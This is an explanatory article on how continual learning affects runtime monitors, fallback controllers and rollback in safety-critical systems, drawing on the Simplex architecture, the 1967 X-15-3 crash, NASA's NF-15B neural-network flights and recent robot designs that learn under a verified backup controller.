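# Does continual learning undermine runtime monitors, fallback controllers and rollback?

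## What runtime recovery needs in order to work

Runtime recovery means keeping an automated system safe after something in it has started to go wrong. Engineers use it when nobody can prove beforehand that a system will always behave safely, which is true of much of the software that runs complicated machines and nearly all software that learns. Its three main tools are runtime monitors, fallback controllers and rollback.

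A runtime monitor is a component that watches a running system and raises an alarm or triggers a response. A household circuit breaker, for example, cuts the power when the current grows too large. A fallback controller is a simpler, trusted controller that takes over when the monitor triggers it. Anti-lock brakes do this when a car's wheels begin to skid, pumping the brakes even if the driver keeps the pedal pressed. Rollback replaces the current version of a system with an earlier saved one, as when someone restores last week's backup after a bad update ruins their phone. Rollback to the original version is usually called a reset.

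*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes how a monitor and a fallback saved an F-16 in May 2016. A student pilot passed out while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, flying nearby, was calling "recover" over the radio for the third time when the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The controller that failed in this case was the pilot, and the rescue did not depend on the reason for the failure.

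Continual learning means changing a system's parameters, memory or skills from experience while the system is in use. The part that changes is called the learner. A thermostat that adjusts its schedule after recording for two weeks when people come home is learning, while one that only turns on the heating when the room gets cold is reacting. Parameters are the numbers inside a model, such as the weights of a neural network, but a system can learn without changing its weights. For example, a language-model assistant that writes notes to a file after each job and reads them before the next may act quite differently in June than it did in January, even with identical weights. The same is true of an assistant that stores small programs it has written and runs them again later, which is one form a skill can take. Reinstalling January's weights while leaving the notes in place would therefore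 not restore the assistant to its January state.

Engineers can test safeguards only on the system they currently have. Continual learning later changes that system, and whether the safeguards still work depends on what they relied on.

### The Simplex architecture

The standard way of combining a monitor with a fallback came out of an effort to let people change control software without stopping the plant. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes factories that kept old code because nobody dared to change it. At one factory, the line manager rejected an improvement that had worked in a pilot plant, because the last attempt to modify several hundred lines of code had brought down the whole process. The usual protection, running copies of the software on several computers and taking a majority vote, did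 not help with upgrades. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the old copies outvote the improved ones, and if they upgrade the majority, the vote can't stop a bug in the new version.

Their alternative, the Simplex architecture, uses a monitor to switch between an unverified high-performance controller and a verified fallback controller. Most of the time the high-performance controller runs the plant, which is the machine or process being controlled. A decision module, which contains the monitor and the switch, checks the plant at short intervals and hands control to the fallback when a problem is imminent. It also has to decide when to hand control back. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, applied this design to a delivery robot with a trained controller. They made the fallback keep control for a minimum time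 because rapid switching between two controllers can make a system unstable even when each is stable alone.

To demonstrate the idea, Sha and his colleagues had a personal computer balance an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a controller keeps correcting it. They invited audiences to rewrite the controller while it ran and to add any bugs they liked. Three years later, *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the design to a standard process in semiconductor manufacturing. *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture*, by the same four authors that year, used the plant's path through its possible states to derive the logic that selects a controller in each sampling period.

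Lui Sha's 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* made the case more general. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, reads it as a technique for joining two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates this with a sorting problem. A programmer has a slow sorting program that is proven correct and a fast one that nobody can verify. The programmer lets the fast one rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any, then checks in a single pass whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program does the sorting. The final output is correct whatever does the fast sorting, even a person working by hand.

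Simplex was built to allow changes to the controller, but in the 1995 design an upgrade happens in stages. The new unit starts up and computes while only a monitor receives its output. The upgrade manager waits for that output to settle before the system turns the old unit off and the new one on. If several units have to change together and one switch fails, the system can go back to the old ones. A learner that updates itself every minute goes through none of these stages unless somebody builds them in.

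### Four recovery conditions

Recovery depends on four conditions.

1. Timely detection: the time from the moment a triggering condition arises to the moment the response begins is no longer than the designers allowed for.
2. A recoverable state: when the response begins, the system is in a state from which the fallback controller can keep it safe.
3. A working fallback: the fallback controller does what its designers verified, on hardware that works and without interference from the learner.
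4. A restorable version: a complete earlier version exists, it was sound when somebody saved it, and it still fits the environment to which it would return.

The first three parts determine what happens in the seconds after an alarm, and the fourth determines what happens over the following hours or months. Many systems have only some of these parts. For example, an image classifier that adapts to its inputs may have no fallback controller, so recovery depends entirely on resetting it to the original model.

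For timely detection, Nigam and Talcott (2023), in *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures*, treat the interval between checks as something to prove adequate. It must be short enough that the system cannot enter a bad state undetected, but shorter intervals require more computing power. Recovery can also start too early. When engineers were designing Auto GCAS, they had pilots fly at the ground and pull up when they became uncomfortable. From these flights, the engineers settled on a limit of 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which recovery was possible. Alert pilots find a recovery a nuisance if it starts much earlier than that, but not if it starts later.

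A fallback needs more than a correct program to work. Sha asks for three properties: faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple component, the simple component runs on time, and it functions correctly under every fault the designers have considered. The requirements for Auto GCAS also forbid an automatic recovery when a supporting subsystem has failed. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a faulty navigation unit, which might cause the system to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

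### The recoverable region

The second condition needs a precise definition, because "can still keep it safe" hides most of the difficulty. Let A be the safe set, the states that break no safety rule at this moment. Let φ(t; x) be the state the system reaches if it starts in state x and the fallback controller runs it for a time t. The recoverable region R is then

R = { x : φ(t; x) is in A for every t ≥ 0 }.

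R holds the states from which the fallback's path stays in the safe set for all later time. It is usually smaller than A. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles an hour, two feet from a wall. The car has not hit anything, so it is in A, but it is far outside R. *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, by Yang, Islam and colleagues, explains that the definition has no time limit because nobody can say in general how long the fallback will need to overcome the plant's momentum towards danger.

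The monitor therefore has to switch before the system leaves R. Waiting until the edge of A is too late, and Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of class slides on Sha's article, compares it to stopping a car just before it hits the wall. Yang and colleagues give a switching rule. At each check, the monitor reads the plant's state and the unverified controller's latest command, and works out every state the command could lead to before the next check. If all of those states are safe, and all the states possible at the next check lie in R, the controller continues. Otherwise the fallback takes over. By induction, a plant that starts in R is in R at every check and stays safe throughout.

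The region R depends on the fallback, the physics of the plant and the safety rules. The learner isn't part of R's definition, so even a large change to the learner doesn't change R.

A change in the physics does move R, and the method of computing R then matters. Engineers can map the region in advance, which requires little onboard computation but usually captures only part of the true region. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the fallback's path from the present state while the system runs. Hobbs and colleagues note that simulation is easier to adapt to a changed environment, since engineers need to update only its parameters. But it also needs accurate forecasts, and those get worse the further ahead the simulation has to run.

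### A car and an obstacle

The whole argument fits into a small calculation. A learner drives a car towards a stationary obstacle. The fallback is full braking. If the car is moving at v metres per second, the monitor and brakes take τ seconds to respond, and the brakes then slow the car by b metres per second every second, the car needs

vτ + v²/(2b)

metres to stop. The first term is the distance the car covers before braking starts and the second is the braking distance. Nigam and Talcott use the same braking term for a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, with a limit of 8 m/s² on braking.

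With v = 20 m/s, τ = 0.1 s and b = 8 m/s², the car needs 2 + 25 = 27 m to stop. A monitor that always triggers at 30 m is safe, with 3 m to spare.

Suppose the learner discovers that it finishes trips sooner at 27 m/s. The car then needs about 48 m to stop. The monitor still triggers at 30 m, as designed, and the car hits the obstacle at roughly 17 m/s. Or suppose the learner keeps to 20 m/s but rain halves the braking to b = 4. The car then needs 52 m to stop and also hits the obstacle.

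A better monitor recomputes the trigger distance from the car's current speed. At 27 m/s it triggers at 48 m and the car stops in time. It doesn't help on the wet road, because its formula still uses b = 8. It triggers at 27 m, and the car reaches the obstacle at about 14 m/s.

The monitor or the backup can change too. If the monitor shares a busy computer with other software and its delay grows to half a second, the car needs 35 m to stop on a dry road at the old speed. If engineers soften the emergency braking to 6 m/s² for passengers' comfort without telling whoever maintains the monitor, the car also needs about 35 m.

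| What changed | Distance needed | Trigger fixed at 30 m | Trigger recomputed from speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27 m | stops | stops |
| Learner: drives at 27 m/s | 48 m | crashes | stops |
| Environment: wet road, b = 4 | 52 m | crashes | crashes |
| Monitor: delay of 0.5 s | 35 m | crashes | crashes |
| Backup: brakes at b = 6 | 35 m | crashes | crashes |

These rows separate failures caused by a change in the learner, in the environment, or in the monitor or backup. The crashes look similar from the outside, so an investigator who knows the car had been learning may well blame the learning. But the remedies have little in common. Rolling the learner back to the version that drove at 20 m/s fixes the failure in the second row but doesn't help with the three below it.

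One cause can also lead to another. If a learner starts taking a shortcut over gravel, the vehicle brakes differently even though the weather hasn't changed. The learner's change comes first, but the monitor fails because of the new road surface, which it can't detect if it tracks only speed.

Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018), in *RSimplex*, acknowledge that the general point applies to Simplex itself. In their example, wheel damage increases the friction on a pendulum's cart, so the safety envelope that engineers calculated for the undamaged cart may no longer be valid. They add a second monitor that estimates how far the plant's motion differs from the model's prediction, and they switch to a more robust fallback when the estimate passes a threshold. This works only if engineers can bound the size of the change beforehand and the sensors and actuators are sound. *SL1-Simplex*, a proposal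 for self-driving vehicles, has the safety system learn new models as the car meets unforeseen conditions. That may be the right response to a wet road, but it means that part of the safety system is learning, so engineers also need to watch for the third cause of failure.

### What a monitor takes for granted

Solving the formula for speed shows that the trigger fixed at 30 m works only up to about 21 m/s, so using it assumes that the learner will not go faster. Engineers make a similar assumption when they choose a threshold by observing how a learner has behaved so far, and they often don't write it down.

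Tuning a monitor to past behaviour can also cause false alarms. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever the driving departs from last month's pattern will do so even if the change is an improvement. People may then switch the monitor off. In a study during the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

Recomputing the braking distance from the current speed removes most of the monitor's dependence on how the learner drives. To remove the rest, the monitor has to allow for the worst the learner could do between the check and the braking. Nigam and Talcott limit their car's acceleration to 2 m/s². If this car has the same limit, a learner that accelerates as hard as possible for the whole tenth of a second raises the distance from 27 m to about 27.5 m. If the monitor includes that extra half metre, the car can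 stop before the obstacle however the learner drives, now or after further learning, as long as the road is dry and the safeguards work. Shields, which block or replace a learning agent's unsafe actions, use the same reasoning.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that a system can be kept safe even when its fallback controller is unverified. A decision module always stores a plan, which is a sequence of commands it has already checked and found would keep the system safe forever. At each step, the fallback controller proposes a new plan that begins with the main controller's next command. If the new plan passes the check, it replaces the stored one. If it fails, the system follows the stored plan. The system therefore stays safe whatever the two controllers output. In a simulation of fifteen F-16s crossing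 a circle, the aircraft kept 1,500 feet apart even though their neural-network controllers occasionally issued unsafe commands.

The theorem requires a correct decision module, a safe initial plan and an accurate model of the plant. The accurate model is the hardest requirement to meet. Mehmood and colleagues reply that conventional control theory also assumes one. That is true, but the theorem still doesn't guarantee the safety of a car on a wet road if its model assumes a dry one.

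For systems of this kind, a change in the learner alone does not undermine recovery, provided that engineers can compute a recoverable region (or check a plan) and test every action against it. Many systems do not meet this condition. For example, nobody can write down the equations of motion for a language model that gives advice, or for the person who takes it. Monitors for such systems usually have to rely on a measurable proxy, such as the model's confidence, because they cannot measure the error directly. A proxy that tracked the error well may not do so after the model changes.

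### Restoring software and restoring the world

Rollback requires a saved version that includes the memory and skills as well as the weights, and that predates the fault. The second requirement links the fourth condition to the first. If an error takes three months to discover and the operators keep one month of saved versions, every version they have contains the error. The 1995 Simplex design allowed the system to destroy the old unit as soon as the new one was running properly, which is sensible when a verified fallback is available. An operator whose only protection is rollback has to keep old versions for much longer.

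Even a sound earlier version may not work well when restored. Sha and colleagues warn that a unit that comes online without information about the plant's current state may behave erratically at first, so their upgrade procedure either transfers that information to the new unit or lets the unit gather it from sensors. A restored version needs this information too. It may also predate a change that the learner had since adapted to. For example, if the learner had taught itself since the summer to brake earlier in the rain, restoring the summer version would undo that adjustment.

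Above all, rollback returns the program to an earlier state but leaves everything outside the program unchanged. If a car is already doing 27 m/s and is 30 m from a wall, restoring the version that drove at 20 m/s does not itself slow the car. The more fundamental difference between rollback and a fallback controller is that the controller can act on the car by braking. Engineers call this forward recovery, which means starting from the current state of the world and steering towards a better one.

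Sometimes a further action can make up for what the software did, as when a bank refunds a mistaken payment, but often no such action exists. If a faulty update sends messages from someone's phone, restoring last week's backup fixes the phone but doesn't remove the messages from other people's phones, and some of those people have already replied.

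## The X-15 crash of 1967 and later adaptive flight control

The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew between 1959 and 1968 to study flight at extreme speeds and altitudes. A B-52 bomber dropped it at about 45,000 feet, and it climbed under rocket power, coasted above most of the atmosphere and glided home, usually within about twelve minutes. Of the three aircraft, only the X-15-3 carried the MH-96, a Honeywell flight control system that adjusted itself in flight. On 15 November 1967, on its 65th flight, the X-15-3 broke up, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the only aerospace accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

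The MH-96 was a simple precursor of modern continual learning. It changed its own parameters while in use, and those changes interfered with the pilot's attempt to recover. However, it changed three numbers by a fixed rule, while a neural network may change millions by training on examples.

### How the MH-96 set its gain

The three numbers were gains, one each for pitch, roll and yaw. A gain sets how strongly a controller responds to an error. In pitch, for example, the pilot's stick commanded a rate of rotation, and the MH-96 moved the tail in proportion to the difference between that rate and the measured one. With a gain of 0.5, a shortfall of two degrees per second moved the tail by one degree.

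The right gain depends on air density. Low in the atmosphere, a small movement of the tail turns the aircraft sharply, while near the top of an X-15 flight the same movement does almost nothing. For the aircraft to respond the same way at every altitude, the gain has to vary inversely with the effect of the tail. A gain that suits thin air is far too high for dense air, where each correction overshoots and the aircraft starts to oscillate.

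Engineers could have measured the air pressure and looked up the gain in a table. The MH-96 did without the measurement. As NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains, it raised the gain until the controls began to tremble on the verge of instability, then held the trembling below a set amplitude. In the reconstruction by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program* (2008), the rule depends on one quantity:

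y = |s| − k

Here s is the controller's output, filtered to keep only the frequencies at which instability should appear, and k is the permitted amplitude. The gain falls when y is positive and rises when y is negative.

Small oscillations were therefore a proxy for whether the gain was high enough. Thompson and Welsh's *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* describes how relying on this proxy could set the gain too low or too high. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's own movements all contain some of the same frequencies, so they could push the gain too low. A large, slow signal could saturate the electronics and hide the oscillation, in which case the gain kept rising and the controls became unstable. The oscillation then grew until the actuators, which move the control surfaces, were moving as fast as they could. At that point it became a limit cycle, an oscillation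 that sustains itself.

The gain was usually some way from its ideal value, but pilots did not notice. They preferred the X-15-3 to the other X-15s for flights out of the atmosphere, because it damped out the wobbles during re-entry sooner. But on two flights the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. On the flight illustrated in the 1971 report, the pilot had commanded only modest pitch and some roll. The same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, and the pitch correction was using all of their available movement.

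### The last flight

Barshi, Statler and Orr set out the flight second by second in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. The B-52 released Adams at 10:30:07. One minute later, at about 90,000 feet, a motor in a wingtip experiment began arcing and sent noise through the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. According to NASA (2015), the motor was an off-the-shelf part that had flown at lower altitudes without trouble. Nobody had tested it in thin air, where its high voltage could arc.

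Thompson and Welsh report from the flight data that the noise frequently drove the MH-96's gains down and slowed their return. Low gain affected the tail and could also switch off the small rockets that steer the aircraft where the air is too thin for the tail to work, because the MH-96 switched them on according to its gain. That may be why Barshi and colleagues describe these rockets as working only intermittently while Adams rocked the wings for an experiment. He exceeded the planned bank angles, and the nose began to drift slowly to the right.

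Adams had meanwhile switched his main attitude instrument to a second mode, which pilots used only occasionally. After he took manual control of the steering rockets at 10:33:05, his responses were consistent with reading the instrument in its usual mode, and he did not correct the drift. The computer and instrument malfunction lights had come on by then, and the aircraft had no reliable backup source of attitude information at that altitude.

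Ground controllers could have told Adams that something was wrong. Their data had turned erratic when the arcing started, and one of them noticed that the aircraft's reported altitude and speed disagreed with radar. Another reported that Adams seemed to have a control problem. Adams radioed that he had lost his pitch and roll dampers, which suppress unwanted rotation. But the flight controller kept telling him he was on heading and looking good. At 10:34:01, Adams said he was in a spin. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* puts the loss of control at 230,000 feet and nearly five times the speed of sound.

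After three turns the aircraft came out of the spin at about 118,000 feet, upside down and diving at 45 degrees, with some height left to recover. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 went into a limit cycle, driving the control surfaces back and forth between the ends of their travel at their top speed of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after that.

### Why the gain did not come down

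The electrical noise is a poor explanation for the final oscillation because it had stopped 44 seconds earlier and had mainly held the gain too low.

The NASA report of 1971 gives two reasons why the gain could stay too high. The first was slack in the mechanical controls. The gain rose to its maximum above the atmosphere and should have fallen as the aircraft descended into thicker air. But the rule lowered the gain only in response to trembling in the controls, which did not start until something disturbed them by more than the slack. The second was saturation, which hid the oscillation from the gain-changing circuit. The report says that saturation occurred immediately after the recovery from the spin, and that the resulting loss of damping and control let the aircraft's motions continue until they exceeded its structural limits. A hidden oscillation is therefore the most likely reason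 the gain did not fall during the 1967 flight, although the report explains that mechanism in detail only for the earlier incidents.

The MH-96 had two channels for each axis, with interlocks to stop a failed circuit from raising the gain too far. Fixed-gain channels ran in parallel with the adaptive ones, so that some damping would remain if the adaptive ones failed. These safeguards protected against broken components and a gain that was too low, but not against a misleading signal that reached both working circuits. The fixed-gain channels also could not lower a gain that was already too high.

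Adams's stick had the same mechanical linkage to the actuators as in an X-15 without the MH-96, but it could add very little while the MH-96's oscillation kept the actuators moving at full speed. He could also have disengaged the MH-96, as procedure required when he took manual control of the steering rockets. Barshi and colleagues conclude that he forgot, and they think that disengaging it would probably have prevented the oscillation. By the final seconds he may have been unable to disengage it, because the accelerations incapacitated him at some point before he died.

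The X-15-3 did not meet the third recovery condition, which requires a fallback that works without interference from the learner. The pilot was the fallback controller, and he shared a set of actuators with the faulty controller. In the Simplex architecture, a switch takes the faulty controller out of the loop before the fallback acts, but in the X-15-3 the overworked pilot had to remember to do this himself.

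### How much of the loss adaptation explains

The arcing motor started the trouble, and a misread instrument and false reassurance from the ground let the heading error grow into a spin. An aircraft with fixed gains might well have spun too. Edwards Air Force Base's caption to a photograph, *X-15 in flight*, therefore oversimplifies when it quotes a NASA report as blaming the crash on "a stable, albeit non-robust adaptive controller". Barshi and colleagues think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it at the first clear signs of malfunction. Those signs were present three minutes before the spin, but nobody acted on them, so the first condition, timely detection, failed for reasons that had little to do with adaptation.

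Adaptation contributed to the crash in two ways. Early on, it weakened control in response to electrical noise. After the spin, it produced the oscillation that prevented recovery from the dive. The second contribution matters more because it removed what was probably Adams's last chance. But none of these accounts establishes that he could have pulled out of the dive without the oscillation, so it is uncertain whether the second condition, a recoverable state, was met.

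Limit cycles can also occur without adaptation. Tremant (1962), in *Operational Experiences and Characteristics of the X-15 Flight Control System*, reported a milder one with the earlier, non-adaptive X-15 system when pilots flew with high gain in dense air. Adaptation explains how the gain became too high in the 1967 crash without anyone choosing it. The fourth condition, a restorable version, is barely relevant here, because seventeen seconds is long enough to disconnect a controller but not to restore an earlier one and check that it works.

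### Simulating the flight with a different controller

Dydek and her colleagues asked whether a modern adaptive controller would have saved the aircraft. Their 2010 article, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, analyses the accident and proposes a replacement for the MH-96. The 2008 conference version describes an earlier simulation in detail.

Dydek and colleagues modelled the aircraft and the MH-96 and simulated a typical high-altitude mission. Eighty seconds into the flight, they cut the effectiveness of the right-hand tail surface by 80 per cent to represent the electrical disturbance. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb and entered a spin. The gains went into a limit cycle. The model did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin.

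They then replaced the MH-96 with a controller that combines a conventional design, tuned for ten points along the planned path, with an adaptive part. One of the changes concerns what the adaptive part learns from. If e is the difference between the aircraft's motion and the desired motion, and e_Δ is the portion that arises because a surface has reached its limit, the controller adapts only to

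e − e_Δ.

It therefore doesn't keep adjusting its parameters in response to an error that no adjustment could correct. The design also limits how large the adaptive parameters can grow. With the same 80 per cent loss, the simulated aircraft completed its mission almost as well as an undamaged one, even though 30 degrees of travel in the weakened surface had the effect of only 6.

The 2008 paper concludes that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely with such a controller. The simulation does not support so strong a claim. The 80 per cent loss was an assumption, chosen because it could produce a similar sequence of events. Thompson and Welsh, who had published data from the flight itself, describe a different fault, in which noise drove the gains down. A simple automatic controller stood in for the pilot, so the simulation left out the possibility of misreading an instrument.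 The model also limits how far a surface can move, while the real oscillation ran at the limit on how fast it can move. Guarantees for hard limits on speed came later, in work such as *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (2019). The simulation does show that an adaptive controller can cope with this kind of damage, but not which feature of the MH-96 was at fault, because the replacement differed in several ways at once. It allowed for surfaces at their limits, measured more of the aircraft's motion, took account of how pitch, roll and yaw affect one another, and rested on a better conventional controller.

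NASA drew a more modest lesson for its Space Launch System, a large rocket. Engineers kept a fixed-gain controller and added an adaptive part that raises the gain when the rocket is far off its commanded attitude and lowers it when unwanted oscillations appear. The MH-96, by contrast, raised the gain whenever there was no oscillation. NASA tested the newer system in 2013 on an F/A-18 jet that imitated the rocket's motion on more than 100 trajectories.

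### The F-15 flights with a neural network

In 2006, NASA flew a modified F-15 with neural networks that learned during flight. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes three small networks, for pitch, roll and yaw, that added corrections to a conventional controller. The networks could update their weights 80 times a second, whenever the aircraft's motion differed enough from the desired motion.

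The engineers capped the size of each network weight. They also set a dead zone, a range of small errors from which the networks would not learn, at 120 per cent of the errors they had seen in moderately aggressive simulated manoeuvres. The networks ran on a separate research computer, while the limits and safety monitors ran on the flight-critical one, so a fault in the networks was less likely to disable those protections.

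The tests of the networks used software to freeze the left half of the horizontal tail. Pulling back on the stick then produced half the usual pitching force and a strong unwanted roll. Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). The ratings below are for fine tracking, with separate figures for pitch and roll where Pilot B gave them.

| Frozen tail position | Pilot A, no learning | Pilot A, learning | Pilot B, no learning | Pilot B, learning |
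|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | pitch 4, roll 7 |
| −2 degrees | 3 | 2 | 3 | pitch 4, roll 7 |
| −4 degrees | 3 | 3 | 3 | pitch 4, roll 4 |

Learning often made the aircraft feel more responsive in pitch. In one of Pilot A's flights, it also cut the unwanted roll by about 30 per cent. But in two of Pilot B's flights it led to a pilot-induced oscillation, in which a pilot's corrections arrive out of step with the aircraft's motion and make it worse. The engineers traced the oscillation mainly to one weight, which fed roll measurements into the pitch correction. A change to a second weight would have cancelled the effect, but the network never made that change because the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone, which kept the network from learning too much.

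In the first column of ratings, Pilot A gave the neutral failure a 5 the first time and a 3 on a later date, although the aircraft was not learning either time. The pilot had learned to fly the damaged aircraft, unconsciously moving the stick diagonally to offset the roll. This left less for the networks to improve and changed the data they learned from.

In a summary of the project, Bosworth reports that the only safety disengagements followed very aggressive pilot inputs. The monitors apparently did not trip on the roll oscillation. This gap in detection was much less dangerous than the one on the X-15-3, because the tail failure was simulated and the conventional controller could fly the aircraft without the networks. NASA later redesigned the networks and reported significantly better results.

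### What regulators ask for

Aviation authorities normally approve a fixed design, so developers who use machine learning usually finish training the model, freeze it and then test it. A system that keeps learning after approval fits this procedure poorly, because the version in flight is no longer the one that passed the tests.

In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, responding to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist people or work alongside them. These categories do not by themselves determine whether an approved model may keep changing in service. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply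 the framework to particular areas of aviation.

The requirements for human oversight are more relevant to the X-15-3 crash. In a 2026 paper for regulators in the Asia-Pacific region, EASA lists alerting, override and recovery among what a workable human role must include, and adds that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". Adams was in the loop and had an override, but nothing alerted him that he had left the MH-96 engaged. The developer of an aircraft that learns in service would also need to show that the override still works after the learning system has changed.

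## Robots that learn under a verified backup controller

On the X-15-3, the pilot had to remember to disconnect the adaptive controller before he could recover the aircraft. Two recent robot designs disconnect the learner automatically while it keeps learning. *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first, the SeC-Learning Machine, and *Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) introduced its successor. Lui Sha, the first author of the original Simplex paper, worked on both.

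Both designs use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and adjusts itself to increase that reward. Developers usually train the program in a simulator, where falls do no damage. But no simulator matches a real robot exactly, so a policy (the rule that turns sensor readings into commands) that keeps the robot walking well in simulation may let it fall on a real floor. Training on the real robot could correct this, as long as something keeps the robot safe during training.

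Both designs provide this protection with a Simplex architecture. The designers call the fallback controller the teacher because the learner also trains on its actions. The teacher calculates its commands from equations of motion and does not learn.

### How the teacher takes over

The simplest test system is a cart-pole, a cart on a track with a pole hinged to its top. The controller pushes the cart back and forth to keep the pole upright. The state s consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and speed of rotation. The target is for all four to be zero, with the cart still in the middle of the track and the pole upright. In the test by Cao and colleagues, the safety rules required the cart to stay within 0.9 metres of the middle and the pole within 0.8 radians (46 degrees) of upright.

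The design reduces the state to a single measure of danger,

sᵀPs,

where P is a fixed 4-by-4 matrix of weights. The measure is zero at the target and grows as the state moves away from it. The states for which sᵀPs ≤ 1 form the safety envelope, an ellipsoid that fits inside the limits on position and angle. Because P gives weight to speeds as well as positions, a pole that is upright but toppling fast can score as badly as one that already leans.

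A coordinator computes this measure at every time step and gives control to the teacher when the measure reaches a threshold ε, which is set below 1. The cart-pole test used ε = 0.6, leaving a margin of 0.4.

If the teacher takes over in state s₀, it aims for the point χs₀ rather than the target itself. The experiments use χ = 0.25, which puts this point three-quarters of the way back to the target, where the danger measure is only about 0.04. The teacher computes a patch around this point. The patch is a smaller ellipsoid with s₀ on its edge.

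To find the patch, the teacher puts the current state into the equations of motion, which gives a simpler model that is roughly valid nearby. It then solves for a feedback rule that meets two requirements. The whole patch must lie inside the safety envelope, and the distance V from the aim point must shrink by at least a fixed factor at every step k:

V(k+1) ≤ βV(k), with β < 1.

Since V never grows, the state never leaves the patch, and since the patch lies inside the envelope, the state stays safe.

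Once the teacher has control, it keeps it for a minimum number of steps, τ. If V₀ is the distance at the start and δ is the distance that counts as close enough, then

τ ≥ (ln δ − ln V₀) / ln β.

With β = 0.8, V₀ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the right-hand side is 17.5, so the teacher needs 18 steps, or 0.6 seconds at the cart-pole's 30 steps per second. In the experiments, Cao and colleagues set τ to 10 steps, which with the same β and V₀ would reduce the distance to about 0.05. The waiting time gives the learner more room for its next mistakes and lets the teacher produce a useful number of examples.

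The examples go into the replay buffer, a store of past experience from which the learner draws random training batches. The learner's command is the sum of a learned part and a fixed part that engineers calculated beforehand. While the teacher has control, the system subtracts the fixed part from the teacher's command and records the remainder as if the learned part had produced it. The learner therefore trains on the teacher's successful recoveries from situations the learner handled badly.

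### Why a bad learner does not break the guarantee

If training goes wrong and the learner's commands become worthless, the coordinator still detects the pole tilting, because it monitors the physical state rather than the learner's confidence or reward. It switches to the teacher at the same level as before. The learner's commands then no longer reach the motor, and the theorem that guarantees safety concerns only the teacher, not the learner's weights, training data or reward. When the learner regains control, the state is well inside the envelope and the same argument applies again.

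A poor learner therefore causes more takeovers, which may slow the robot down but should not make it unsafe. Cao and colleagues use the term "lifetime safety" for safety at every stage of learning, whether or not the learning succeeds.

The examples also pass only from the teacher to the learner, so the teacher still works as a backup if they mislead the learner. If the teacher trained on the learner's experience, the learner's errors could spread to it.

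### The assumptions behind the proof

The most important assumption is a limit on how wrong the teacher's model can be. In both proofs, the true motion equals the model's prediction plus an unknown error h, and a number κ must bound h within the patch. Cao and colleagues bound how quickly the error can vary from one state to another, and set κ to 0.02. Their proof also requires the error to be zero at the aim point, which would not hold under a constant disturbance such as a steady wind. Mao and colleagues instead bound the size of the error. This allows a constant disturbance, but the teacher then brings the robot only near the aim point. Both groups chose a value for κ, and neither reported measuring the error it was meant to bound.

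The sensors also have to be accurate. The coordinator and the teacher use the same state estimate, so a faulty tilt sensor could delay the takeover and then make the teacher steer towards the wrong point.

Solving for a patch also causes delay. Cao and colleagues say it usually takes 0.01 to 0.04 seconds, while one step lasts 0.033 seconds, so they keep the teacher running alongside the learner to have a recent solution always ready. The age of that solution depends on the computer. Mao and colleagues wrote their own solver, which took 14 milliseconds on a desktop, 36 on a computer made for robots and 150 on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. At 30 steps per second, a solution from the Raspberry Pi would be more than four steps old. They also found that one standard solver gave unstable results on some machines, and replaced it. A fallback controller that has to solve an optimisation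 problem before it can act is less simple than the one Sha had in mind in 2001.

The margin must also cover whatever the learner does between two checks. The coordinator checks the state but not the command the learner is about to send, whereas the switching rule described earlier computes every state a command could lead to. Both proofs assume that the state at takeover lies exactly on the trigger boundary, although the learner may carry it past that boundary before the next check. With the published cart-pole settings, the patch is guaranteed to fit inside the envelope only if the teacher takes over at a measure of about 0.73 or less. The guarantee therefore holds only if the learner cannot raise the measure from just under 0.6 to more than 0.73 in a thirtieth of a second.

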